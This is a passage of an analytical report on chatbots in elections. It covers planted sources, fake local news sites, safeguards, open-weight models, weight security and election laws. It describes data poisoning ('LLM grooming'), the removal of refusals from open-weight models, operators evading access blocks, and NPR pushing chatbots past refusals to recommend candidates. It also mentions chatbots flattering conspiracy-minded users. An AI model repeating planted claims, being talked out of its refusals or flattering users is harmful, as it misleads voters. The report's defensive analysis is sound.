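Greene and Shapiro blame the earlier alarm mostly on small tests, because a few models' answers to a few questions are weak evidence about chatbots in general. The choice of questions matters at least as much as the number of models and questions tested.

Suppose people ask a chatbot 100,000 questions about a war, and 500 of them concern stories that only Kremlin-aligned sites have covered. The chatbot repeats a false claim in 70% of its answers to those 500 questions and in 1% of the rest. That makes 350 + 995 = 1,345 answers containing a false claim, or about 1.3% of the total. Researchers who sampled all the questions would correctly report that rate, while researchers who tested only the 500 would correctly report 70%. The lower rate is a better guide to what ordinary users see, and the higher one to what an attacker can achieve by choosing the subject.

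The studies also count different things. A chatbot may cite a Russian state site to rebut it, and GDI accepts that such citations can be harmless if the answer identifies the source and gives context. Counting citations will therefore produce a higher figure than counting endorsements.

How often a chatbot cites hostile states' sources can also depend heavily on the language it answers in. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The rate didn't rise as the election approached, so the researchers attribute these citations mainly to the way the assistants find sources. An audit in English alone would have missed most of them.

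Pravda and its imitators have probably not corrupted chatbots' answers in general, despite what some headlines implied. But chatbots are vulnerable on subjects with little coverage, and elections produce such subjects when voters most need accurate answers. For example, a false report that a polling station has closed may be the only thing on the web about it for several hours.

### Websites posing as local news

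Planted material can be domestic, and even true. Shortly before the midterms, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann at the top and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, according to *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026). The Beacon presents itself as a local news outlet, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann.

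The site was one of ten posing as local news, each promoting a single Democrat in a competitive House race, within a network of 37 sites. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those in NPR's test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites. McCann may well have had a detailed plan, so the deception was in presenting campaign material as independent reporting.

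Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting the same sites. Developers can evidently reduce this problem, although one test doesn't show how well Google's defences would work against a more careful network.

### Giving the chatbot better sources

Developers can make chatbots less dependent on search results. ChatGPT now uses data from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organization that works with state and local officials to compile deadlines, voting locations and registration rules. OpenAI had this working in the United States by October 20, 2026. Anthropic announced a similar arrangement for Claude.ai.

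OpenAI also arranged for the Associated Press to supply live vote counts for the United States and Brazil after the polls close. ChatGPT can then check a false claim of victory against the count, but the figures are less useful for checking a rumour about why one county has stopped counting.

A banner is a simpler safeguard. When someone asks about registration, polling places or election dates, Claude.ai displays a link to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service. The link is separate from the model's answer, so it can lead voters to reliable information even if a false page has made that answer wrong, but only if they click on it.

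Another safeguard is to make sure the model searches the web. When Anthropic tested more than 600 questions about the midterms, Claude Opus 4.7 searched for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. Searching protects voters from outdated training data but exposes the model to planted pages, so it works best when the developer controls which sources the model relies on.

Source ranking favours election offices and established news outlets over unknown sites. GDI also proposes a regularly updated list of hostile states' sites for chatbots to exclude. The list would block known sites but not newly registered ones. Strict ranking can also bury a small local newspaper that is the only outlet reporting a real problem.

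Even official sources need some scrutiny. The Brennan Center's Lawrence Norden told Hendrix that many of the broken links chatbots gave his team were to Department of Justice and CISA pages, often ones the Trump administration had removed. He didn't know what chatbots should do if a formerly trusted agency started publishing false information about elections. A developer could at least check federal claims against those of the state and local offices that run elections.

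### Familiar falsehoods rarely fool them

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026, they put 20 questions about each of ten states to every model, in English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. Five of the 20 questions contained or implied a misleading claim, such as asking how many noncitizens vote in Texas "without getting caught".

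The models rebutted such claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. They affirmed them in four of 300 English answers and seven of 300 Spanish ones. No model affirmed them in more than 4% of its English answers. Most of the other answers were vague. Meta's Muse Spark took no clear position in 22% of its English answers, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in 18%.

The Brennan Center pressed chatbots harder in tests between February and August. Its researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and repeatedly questioned the chatbots' answers. Every chatbot disputed every theory, often while praising the user's patriotism or concern. Norden had expected the chatbots to give in, because they tend to agree with users.

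The details were less reliable. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error. A user who already suspects a cover-up may take a broken government link as confirmation.

Both tests used claims that journalists and officials had been rebutting for years. The models in de la Fuente and colleagues' study did worse on vaguer concerns. When asked about illegal ballot collection in North Carolina, only Grok rebutted the claim. The researchers call their results a best case and warn that the findings may not apply to new or very local falsehoods. Norden is more hopeful, since new election rumours usually repeat old themes.

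### Ordinary questions go wrong more often

The same models did much worse when voters' questions were innocent. In de la Fuente and colleagues' test, 71% of English answers about how to vote were accurate and complete, but only 55% of Spanish ones were. About 12% of the English answers were outdated or wrong, and the other incomplete English answers left out something a voter might need. GPT-5.5 did best in English at 89%, and Muse Spark did worst at 61%.

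These figures probably overstate the national problem, because the team chose several states because they had recent rule changes or lawsuits. The team also ran each question only once. It accessed five of the six models through programming interfaces, which may lack the safeguards in the companies' own apps.

A larger test covered seven chatbots and 63 close races, using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) describes the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, written for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which commissioned the test. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared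 with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

NPR reported these findings the day before the election (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers partly used its programming interface. The nonprofit said it had compared those answers with ones from Claude's website and found them similar (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*). Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

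NPR also asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All of them declined at first, but after two or three prompts, including a claim that the user was "in a hurry", all but Gemini listed candidates for at least some of the invented voters. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to produce such answers and didn't represent normal use. Anthropic said its lists only matched candidates to the criteria NPR had given, and that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one September week. Meta pointed to its spending on safety, and SpaceX, which makes Grok, didn't respond. A chatbot that both recommends candidates and treats fake local newspapers as reliable could present a campaign's advice as its own.

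The Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). It found that the chatbots didn't name a congressional district 48% of the time, and that when they did, they were wrong 22% of the time. About 41% of the guides (0.52 × 0.78) had the right district. OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships with Democracy Works didn't prevent significant errors. Amazon paused the feature in Alexa after the Post contacted the company.

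One test was much more favourable. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in early 2026, compared with error rates of 7% to 8% a few months earlier. But the test covered only three states and didn't count omissions as errors. ChatGPT's list of candidates for governor was incomplete 89% of the time, and only 39% of its answers mentioned the state's election website.

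### Telling planted falsehoods from ordinary mistakes

A wrong answer looks the same to a voter whatever caused it, but the developer needs to know the cause to fix it.

| What the chatbot did | Apparent cause | Sign of a hostile actor? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's model backed a false story about Ukrainian officials and cryptocurrency | A sanctioned Russian outlet published it | Yes |
| ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon on a House race | Unknown operators disguised campaign material as news | Yes, though the claim may be true |
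| ChatGPT put a Georgia county in the wrong congressional district | A hobbyist's website had it wrong | No |
| Five of six models gave Arizona voters an old deadline for fixing a signature | The law had changed | No |
| Muse Spark gave November 4 as Election Day | Unclear | No |

In the American tests, the last three kinds of error were much more common. De la Fuente and colleagues found that government sites supplied 60% of the citations for ordinary voting questions, and that no model favoured partisan sources. They saw no evidence in the citations that anyone had manipulated training data. These findings are reassuring about search, but they are weaker evidence about training data, because a model doesn't cite what it learned in training.

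The accidental error in the Georgia case matters for security because it shows that someone could mislead a major chatbot on purpose. The man behind the website, who corrected the error, told the Post he was "just a guy with a laptop" and was surprised that ChatGPT had cited him.

A developer needs a record of the pages behind each answer to find the cause of an error. If the sources are several new sites with the same text and no named owner, which suggests a planted story, the developer should exclude them. An old page on a county website suggests neglect, so the developer should tell the county about it. Keeping official pages current also makes it harder to plant false information, because it leaves fewer topics without reliable information for an attacker to exploit.

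Before release, developers can test whether a chatbot repeats planted falsehoods. They could put claims about imaginary polling places on private test pages, let the chatbot search those pages, and count how often it repeats the claims as fact. They could also hide instructions to the chatbot on some of the pages. When an unfamiliar website is the only source for a report that a polling station has closed, the chatbot should say that it can't confirm the closure and give the voter the election office's phone number.

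## What safeguards remain when the model is outside the developer's control?

When a developer publishes a model's weights or somebody steals them, other people can run the model on their own computers. The developer then can't see how they use it, close their accounts or correct the model's mistakes. The only safeguards left are the ones inside the model, and most of those don't last. Some influence operations already run their own models, but many still use hosted ones, where companies can find the operations.

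### What stops working

| Safeguard | What happens on someone else's computer |
|---|---|
| Identity checks, rate limits and bans | There are no accounts to check, limit or close |
| Monitoring | The developer receives no requests to examine |
| Classifiers on requests and outputs | The user can leave them out |
| System prompt | The user writes their own |
| Later corrections | Existing copies stay as they were |
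| Trained refusals | They work at first |

People with the right skills can remove a model's built-in refusals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users have neither the skill nor a reason to do so, and the main concern is highly motivated users. But they don't each have to remove the refusals themselves, because a capable team can republish an altered model for everyone else to download, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. People have already altered thousands of open-weight text models in this way, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

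A company can also weaken an open-weight model's refusals by accident when it retrains the model for an ordinary job, such as answering customers' questions. The model may then comply with requests it used to refuse.

A developer can't correct copies of a model that people have already downloaded. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do that for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people have been downloading more than three million times a month. If a developer learns the week before a vote that its open-weight model writes unusually convincing fake polling notices, it can publish a better version, but a hostile user will keep the old one.

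### Keeping weights from thieves

Developers protect weights mainly by limiting how many people and programs can access them. NCSC and CISA recommend access controls during research as well as after launch, and separate environments for sensitive code and data. For example, the engineers who design a chatbot's menus shouldn't have access to the weights, and someone who breaks into the payroll system shouldn't be able to reach the machines that run the model. The agencies also want developers to compute a hash of the weights as soon as training ends, so that any later tampering can be detected.

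A hosted model has to stay connected to its users, and a thief could use that connection to steal the weights. Limiting how much data can leave helps, because the model's answers are far smaller than its weights. If the weights fill one terabyte and the machines can send out only one megabyte a second, copying everything would take nearly 12 days, and someone should notice the theft before it is complete.

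*Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND, sets out five security levels based on how capable an attacker the developer can withstand. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders, and level 5 is meant to stop a state that has made stealing the model's weights a top priority. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for level 5, with strictly partitioned systems and links that can physically carry data in only one direction.

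Little is publicly known about which level the leading labs meet. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker said that labs don't disclose this and guessed that most were between levels 2 and 3, with a few starting on level 4. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, also undated, gives a similar estimate and suggests that level 5 could take five years of research. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, say only that most frontier developers "might already" follow the practices that the lower levels require. Labs should publish an outside auditor's verdict on their level, since doing so wouldn't help thieves much.

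Securing the weights doesn't prevent every kind of copying. NCSC and CISA note that an attacker may be able to reconstruct what a model does by sending it many questions, so developers also need to watch for unusual patterns of requests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are concerned with the theft of training methods, which are harder to protect because they are spread among many people and documents. A state that stole them could train a model without any safeguards.

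Theft of model weights is a smaller problem for elections than for hacking or weapons, because a propagandist doesn't need the best model and can legally download one that is only months behind. Good weight security is part of secure by design, and developers should have it in place at release, but it will do little to protect voters.

### What a developer can do before publishing

A developer that plans to publish weights has to do its safety work before release, and should test the model assuming that others will remove its refusals. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of the model for biological and cyber misuse, then compared them with other open and closed models to estimate how much danger the release would add.

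Developers could do the same for elections. They could test a version of the model without refusals on a simulated influence campaign, like the one Anthropic scores out of 32, and compare its score with that of the best open-weight model already available. If the new model scores 24 and the old one 23, publishing the new one adds little. But Tse and colleagues warn that small increases add up. Ten releases that each gain one point would add ten, even though every developer could truthfully say its own model made little difference.

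Filtering the training data has the best evidence behind it. Users can't recover knowledge that a model never had. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards before training. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as models with safeguards added after training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. But *Open Technical Problems* reports that a filter OpenAI used for gpt-oss was ineffective, and that filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for general tendencies such as toxicity.

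Political persuasion is much harder to filter out of training data than virology. A filter can recognize a laboratory protocol by its vocabulary, and few users will miss the protocol once it is removed. Persuasion appears in speeches, editorials, history books, advertisements and family arguments, and a model trained on none of these would write badly about almost everything. It also couldn't help a candidate or explain to a voter why a slogan is misleading.

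Deception also has no subject matter of its own. "The polling station at the library has closed" helps voters if it is true, but can keep them from voting if it is false. A propagandist can put the lie in the request, so the model only has to be able to write a notice. Tse and colleagues identify the same weakness in filters for dangerous science, since a model can still use information that someone gives it later.

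The prospects are slightly better for image generators. A developer could leave photographs of current politicians out of the training data, so that the published model couldn't generate their likenesses. But users could later fine-tune the model on such photographs, and even without fine-tuning, it could generate pictures of invented people stuffing ballot boxes.

Researchers are also trying to train models so that their safeguards are difficult to remove, but these methods are not yet reliable. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, the best ones have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Another idea is to keep a dangerous ability in a separate part of the model and leave that part out of the published version, but researchers have shown this only on a small scale.

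Staged release is more practical. Z.AI, a Chinese company, first let selected security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model, then offered it more widely as a hosted service, and published the weights only after completing its safety tests. In a release like this, the testers and the investigators who monitor the hosted version can find problems while the company can still fix them. A developer could also avoid publishing a powerful voice or image model in the weeks before a major national vote. The delay for honest users would be short, although some country is nearly always about to vote.

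Licence terms can forbid election deception, which gives law-abiding companies a reason to comply and gives the websites that host models grounds for removing a copy. But Tse and colleagues report that restrictions often go missing when people alter a model and upload it again, and a covert operation will ignore them anyway.

A developer can build a watermark into an image or voice model, so that the model marks its output without separate software. Users can remove this watermark too, and more easily than they can remove one from a hosted service's pictures, because they control the model that adds it. It is still worth including because careless users won't bother to remove it.

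### The case for publishing anyway

Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI and so have a stake in the matter, make a good case for open weights. With them, researchers can examine what happens inside a model and check the developer's claims about it, which they often can't do through a hosted service. Smaller companies can compete without training a model from scratch. People can adapt a model to languages that large firms neglect, and governments and newspapers don't have to depend on a handful of companies in two countries.

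Some of these benefits matter for elections in particular. An election office can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so that voters' records never reach an AI company. Individuals can do the same to keep their political questions private. People who run the weights themselves can also avoid external filters that censor political content, such as Moonshot's.

The main argument against publishing a model is that the developer can't undo it or control who gets access. A developer that hosts its model can cut off a foreign intelligence agency while still serving a university, but it can't do so once anyone can download the model. Responsibility also becomes unclear. If one company publishes a model, a stranger removes its refusals and a third person uses it to fake an official's statement, voters may have nobody to hold to account except the third person, whom they will probably never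 find.

I would not base the decision to release a text model's weights on the risk of election abuse. Open-weight models can already write fluent propaganda, so withholding another of similar ability would barely hinder hostile users while depriving honest ones of a lot. The case for delaying release is stronger when a model would be clearly more capable than anything people can already download, especially if it clones voices or makes realistic video.

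### Do hostile actors switch to open models?

If a hosted model refuses to write propaganda but a slightly weaker open-weight model will write it, the refusal may achieve little. The Ministral models' scores on InfoOps Bench showed that some open-weight models will write almost anything. Before the 2024 US election, technology company founder Daniel Miessler said that open models were probably the most powerful tools available to deceivers, according to SIGNAL Media's *Disinformation in the Age of AI*. The tools operators have used since then only partly support his view.

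CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, is the clearest example of an operation running its own model. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that the network very likely uses altered versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers, which Russian military intelligence reportedly helped fund. Meta's policy against using Llama for disinformation evidently did not prevent this. John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who very likely runs the sites, had complained that Western models were biased against Russian views.

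The switch to Llama 3 had a drawback. The model came in a small version that was easy to run, but removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. Some of CopyCop's articles went online with the model's own remarks still in them, including one about its knowledge cutoff date. These mistakes helped investigators identify the model.

But they didn't ruin the operation. CopyCop created at least 300 websites in 2025, and Recorded Future found that its stories regularly rated 3 or 4 out of 6 for reach. Pro-Russian influencers shared the stories, and clumsy writing apparently didn't put their followers off. A better model might have made the sites more convincing, but the network already had an audience.

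A model can refuse to help with a campaign without stopping it, as a Chinese case shows. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi in mid-October 2025, when she was about to become Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user returned and asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the refusal had delayed the operators by about two weeks at most.

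The user's other reports described a staff of hundreds and experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese open-weight models, on local computers. OpenAI couldn't confirm this. It did find traces of the campaign against Takaichi, but the videos had single-digit view counts, and the most popular meme on one site had 108 views. In another report, the user said a unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them had drawn more than 300 shares or comments.

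Researchers traced several fake pictures from the pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload to Flux, an image generator made by a German company, according to *A pro-Russia disinformation campaign is using free AI tools* (2025). Some versions of Flux are open-weight, but the pictures don't show whether the operators ran one of these themselves or used a website.

Many operators nevertheless go to some trouble to use hosted models. OpenAI blocks access from Russia, so the people promoting the supposed International Burke Institute disguised their location to reach ChatGPT, then told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. OpenAI banned them in 2026. The Russians and Iranians behind the false fronts of October 2026 also used ChatGPT. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that US adversaries had been planning campaigns with both ChatGPT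 and Claude, though it wasn't clear whether the campaigns were for the midterms.

Resources explain some of the difference. Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, finds that Russian operators mostly use what they can get on the open market because they can't afford to develop their own systems, while Chinese operators can draw on strong domestic models. Some operators plan with ChatGPT and use other models for the rest of the work, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025).

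This evidence probably exaggerates how much hostile actors depend on hosted models, because most of it comes from AI companies' own threat reports.

One case suggests that operators don't always replace the AI tools they lose. After OpenAI and Meta exposed an operation called Stop News, its use of AI-generated images fell drastically, according to the French agency VIGINUM, which OpenAI quotes. VIGINUM examined what the operation published, so a switch to another image generator would not explain the fall.

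The effect of a safeguard on a hosted model depends on who it blocks and what they do next. Suppose it blocks 90% of attempts, and that 20% of blocked pranksters switch to an open-weight model, compared with 90% of blocked state operators. It would then prevent 72% of the pranksters' attempts (0.9 × 0.8) but only 9% of the state operators' (0.9 × 0.1). Nobody knows the real rates, but state operators probably switch more often, since a state has staff who can run a model and a prankster may lose interest.

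Against states, the developer's investigations of misuse may be the more valuable safeguard. The Chinese operators could plan their campaign without ChatGPT's help, but one of them kept using it to edit reports, which gave OpenAI a description of the whole programme. An operator who moves entirely to local models gives up that convenience, and investigators can no longer learn about the campaign this way.

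## What do pledges and laws require of developers?

Hardly any law requires developers to stop their tools from making election fakes. Most rules that bind developers are about marking what their tools produce, while laws against deceptive content apply mainly to the people who publish it. Beyond that, voters depend on companies' promises, and the best-known promise was about the 2024 elections.

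### The Munich accord

On February 16, 2024, less than four weeks after the New Hampshire robocall, 20 companies announced *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. Seven more signed later.

The accord contains eight commitments. Companies promised to develop tools that watermark, detect and label realistic AI-generated content, and to assess their models for the risk of abuse, according to Michigan Public's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024). They also promised to look for deceptive election content on their platforms, respond to it and tell the public what they were doing. The accord covers convincing fake audio, video and images, but not text.

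The accord set no test that a generator had to pass and no penalty for doing nothing. The Brennan Center (2024) called the pledges "entirely unenforceable". Its elections director, Lawrence Norden, wanted companies to report their progress and spending at least quarterly. He told Governing that even full compliance with the accord would only slow the deceptive use of AI, partly because it didn't mention unsecured open-source systems.

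Some important companies never joined. Midjourney, which did worst in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test that spring, isn't on the list of signatories that Sen. Mark Warner's office (2024) published in May.

Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote to every signatory that month to ask what it had done. In OpenAI's reply, Makanju described metadata on images, a watermark in an unreleased voice tool, and a detector for DALL·E 3 pictures that outside researchers could apply to test. A company can keep such a promise without solving much of the problem. OpenAI's detector, for example, recognized about 98% of DALL·E's images but only 5% to 10% of those from competitors such as Midjourney, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT).

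The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed the companies' work a year after the Munich pledge and concluded that voluntary commitments can't replace enforceable rules and outside oversight. Its ratings can't show whether companies kept their word. According to the appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the reviewers accepted the companies' written claims without checking them independently. A company could therefore earn a good rating with a thorough report on a weak safeguard.

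The accord's title ties it to 2024, and nothing comparable replaced it. In a June 2026 letter published by Verified Voting (2026), a coalition asked companies to commit to the accord for future elections, label generated content, restrict election-related uses, act on users' reports and publish regular transparency reports.

### What CDT recommended, and what companies did

CDT's brief of July 2024 is more useful than the accord for judging a developer, because its 22 recommendations are specific enough to check.

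| CDT's recommendation | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban realistic, deceptive images, video and audio of political figures and events | OpenAI turns scenes of election interference into cartoons, while other generators still made realistic ones |
| Ban campaign work, at least for now | OpenAI bans mass messaging but allows planning and translation; Anthropic allows campaigning |
| Don't release tools that clone real people's voices | ElevenLabs and others offer them, with some restrictions |
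| Don't use stored memories to personalize political answers | OpenAI's election statement has no such rule |
| Send voters to official sources | OpenAI and Anthropic use Democracy Works, and OpenAI adds links to official sites |
| Put machine-readable marks in images, video and audio | OpenAI and Google do this for much of their output |
| Publish figures on violations and errors every quarter in election years | OpenAI publishes case reports, but its election statement gives no error rates |

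Companies have mostly adopted measures that drive away few users. Some measures do sacrifice income, such as OpenAI's refusal to run political advertisements. But companies have largely ignored CDT's advice on voice cloning, which would have required them to withhold a popular product.

The recommendation on memory deserves more attention. If a chatbot remembers that one user worries about climate change and another supports Trump, it may give them different accounts of the same ballot measure. CDT warns that this could polarize voters and would be hard for researchers to detect, because they would have to invent a detailed history for each test user.

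CDT meant its advice against campaign work to be temporary. It recognized that AI could help a challenger compete with a well-funded incumbent, but thought that nobody yet knew enough about the risks. One of its examples is Eagle AI, software that searches voter rolls and prepares bulk challenges to people's registrations, which can overwhelm an election office with paperwork and threaten eligible voters' registrations. Because this involves no deceptive message to voters, refusals and watermarks aimed at fake news would not stop it.

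The brief also proposes letting users donate their conversations to vetted researchers. The researchers could then study real use without asking a company for everyone's records, though the volunteers won't be typical users and won't include propagandists.

Several large companies had published too little by June 2026 for this kind of comparison. Besides the gaps at Google, Meta and xAI, Tech Policy Press found that Microsoft hadn't updated the election commitments it made before 2024. Some smaller companies did better, and ElevenLabs, Mistral and Snap all had election rules. Perplexity bans campaign use, but the election information page it launched in 2024 was no longer active.

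### Warner's letters and the charge of backsliding

Warner tried again before the midterms. In a letter of March 16, 2026, published in *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026), he wrote to 17 companies, this time including Midjourney and xAI. He asked makers of generators to:

- attach provenance data and prominent visible watermarks to everything their tools make, and require businesses that resell the tools to do the same;
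- share their detection methods with social networks, rival developers and trusted news organizations;
- staff a rapid-response channel where verified journalists and civil society groups can have suspicious media checked;
- look for impersonation campaigns themselves and promptly tell the victims.

The last two would help most in the final days of a campaign. A journalist can use a public detector to check a picture for a mark, but someone inside the company may also be able to search its records for the request that produced the picture. If someone clones a county clerk's voice, the clerk can warn voters only after learning about it.

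No company's reply to this letter seems to be public. OpenAI's election plan, published that spring, meets the request for provenance data and offers to help social networks use it. It doesn't promise a rapid-response channel for newsrooms or a warning to people whom users impersonate.

In May, Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, sent their own questions to seven companies. According to *Lawler, Gottheimer Press for Accountability From AI Companies Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026), they were concerned about political bias as well as misinformation. In their letter, released by Rep. Mike Lawler's office (2026), they argue that as chatbots replace search engines, chatbot makers' duties come to resemble a broadcaster's or publisher's more than a software company's. They gave the companies 30 days to answer.

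By October, senior Democrats were accusing the industry of "backsliding" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*). Warner, Senator Alex Padilla and Representatives Jim Himes and Joe Morelle urged companies to "enhance--not reduce" their election work in the last days before the vote, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Warner told reporters on October 21 that he had sent 25 companies a "fairly testy letter" about their promise to remove or clearly label AI-generated election fakes. "They have hugely failed at this," he said (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*).

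Warner was running for re-election at the time, but independent tests partly support him. In those tests, Gemini and Meta AI made convincing fakes more easily than in the spring, though OpenAI and most social networks had improved. "Backsliding" therefore accurately describes only some of the companies. The promise was also about 2024, so it is hard to call the failures of 2026 a breach of it.

Letters like these have had little force because companies could ignore them. That will change somewhat on January 3, 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress and gain subpoena power, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Committees could then demand the test results and error rates that companies have kept private.

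### Whom the binding rules bind

| Rule | Who has to comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| California's AI Transparency Act | Makers of image, video and audio generators with over a million monthly users | Add provenance data and offer a free detector |
| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | Developers, and organizations that publish deepfakes | Developers mark output; publishers disclose deepfakes |
| US state election deepfake laws | Mostly campaigns and other publishers | Label deceptive media or don't publish it |
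| Brazil's electoral court rules | Campaigns and platforms | Keep deepfakes out of campaigns; label other AI material |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (a US bill) | People who distribute the content | Don't knowingly spread deceptive AI content about federal candidates |
| Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act (a US bill) | The federal Election Assistance Commission | Publish voluntary guidelines for election offices |

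California's act comes closest to secure by default because it requires large developers to put hidden provenance data in their output, whether or not users ask for it. They must also let users add a visible label. A developer that licenses its generator to another business must require in the contract that the business preserve the marking, and must withdraw the licence if it learns that the business has disabled the marking. The state can seek $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. From January 2027, websites that host models for download may not knowingly offer a generator that doesn't add the required marks, so the law will have some effect on open-weight models.

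But a company can comply with the act while its generator still makes fake ballot photographs for anyone who asks. Having a detector also doesn't mean anyone uses it, as Ahmed found with chatbots.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act became applicable on August 2, 2026. Developers must make generated text, images, audio and video detectable by machine, as far as technically feasible. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to comply, so the August date is firmer for newer ones. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Organizations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, though the duty is lighter for satire and art. People acting in a non-professional capacity are exempt from the disclosure duty.

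The EU also treats AI systems meant to influence elections as high-risk, which brings heavier duties. The category depends on the use the developer intends, so a general chatbot would usually fall outside it even if a propagandist used it only to influence elections.

*Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 US states had laws on political deepfakes by June 2026. Most require a label on AI-generated political advertisements. Maryland and Texas ban some deceptive media outright, while Virginia lets candidates sue over deepfakes of themselves. These laws can deter formally organized campaigns, but foreign intelligence services have no reason to comply with labeling rules.

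Brazil's Superior Electoral Court adopted stricter rules in February 2024. It banned deepfakes from campaigns, required labels on other AI-generated material, and made platforms liable if they don't promptly remove certain illegal content during the election period. Candidates who use deepfakes can lose their registration or office, which is a much stronger deterrent than a fine, at least for domestic campaigns. The court also revises its rules before each election, so it can respond to new tools faster than most legislatures can.

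OpenAI supports both of the American bills in the table. As Tech Policy Press points out, neither appears to place any burden on the companies whose models make the deceptive media. The bill on deceptive content could apply to someone who distributed a recording like the Biden robocall. But it covers only content about federal candidates, so it would not cover a fake polling notice or a picture of an invented clerk destroying ballots. OpenAI may sincerely think that the person who spreads a lie should answer for it, and that is a reasonable position. Still, lawmakers can learn little from its support about which duties it would accept for itself.

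### What the California rulings leave possible

California passed two laws in 2024 that went beyond labelling. Assembly Bill 2655 required large platforms to remove or label certain deceptive election content. Assembly Bill 2839 let people sue anyone who knowingly and maliciously distributed such content near an election. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*, and X and the satirical site The Babylon Bee brought related cases.

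In August 2025, federal judge John Mendez rejected both laws. He held that the platform law conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that stops courts from treating online services as the publisher of what their users post. He held that the law against distributors violated the First Amendment because it singled out speech for its content, which a state can do only with a narrow law that serves a compelling purpose. Mendez thought that California had less restrictive options, including answering false speech with true speech.

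California's treatment of satire was a particular problem. The state let people publish parodies if they added a disclaimer, but the disclaimer had to be so large that it would have filled the screen in Kohls's video, making the parody less effective.

Mills reports that judges have since also struck down Hawaii's deepfake law and, in September 2026, Montana's, though the Montana ruling was narrow. These decisions don't bind judges in other states, but they make broad bans on political deepfakes look like a poor way to protect voters.

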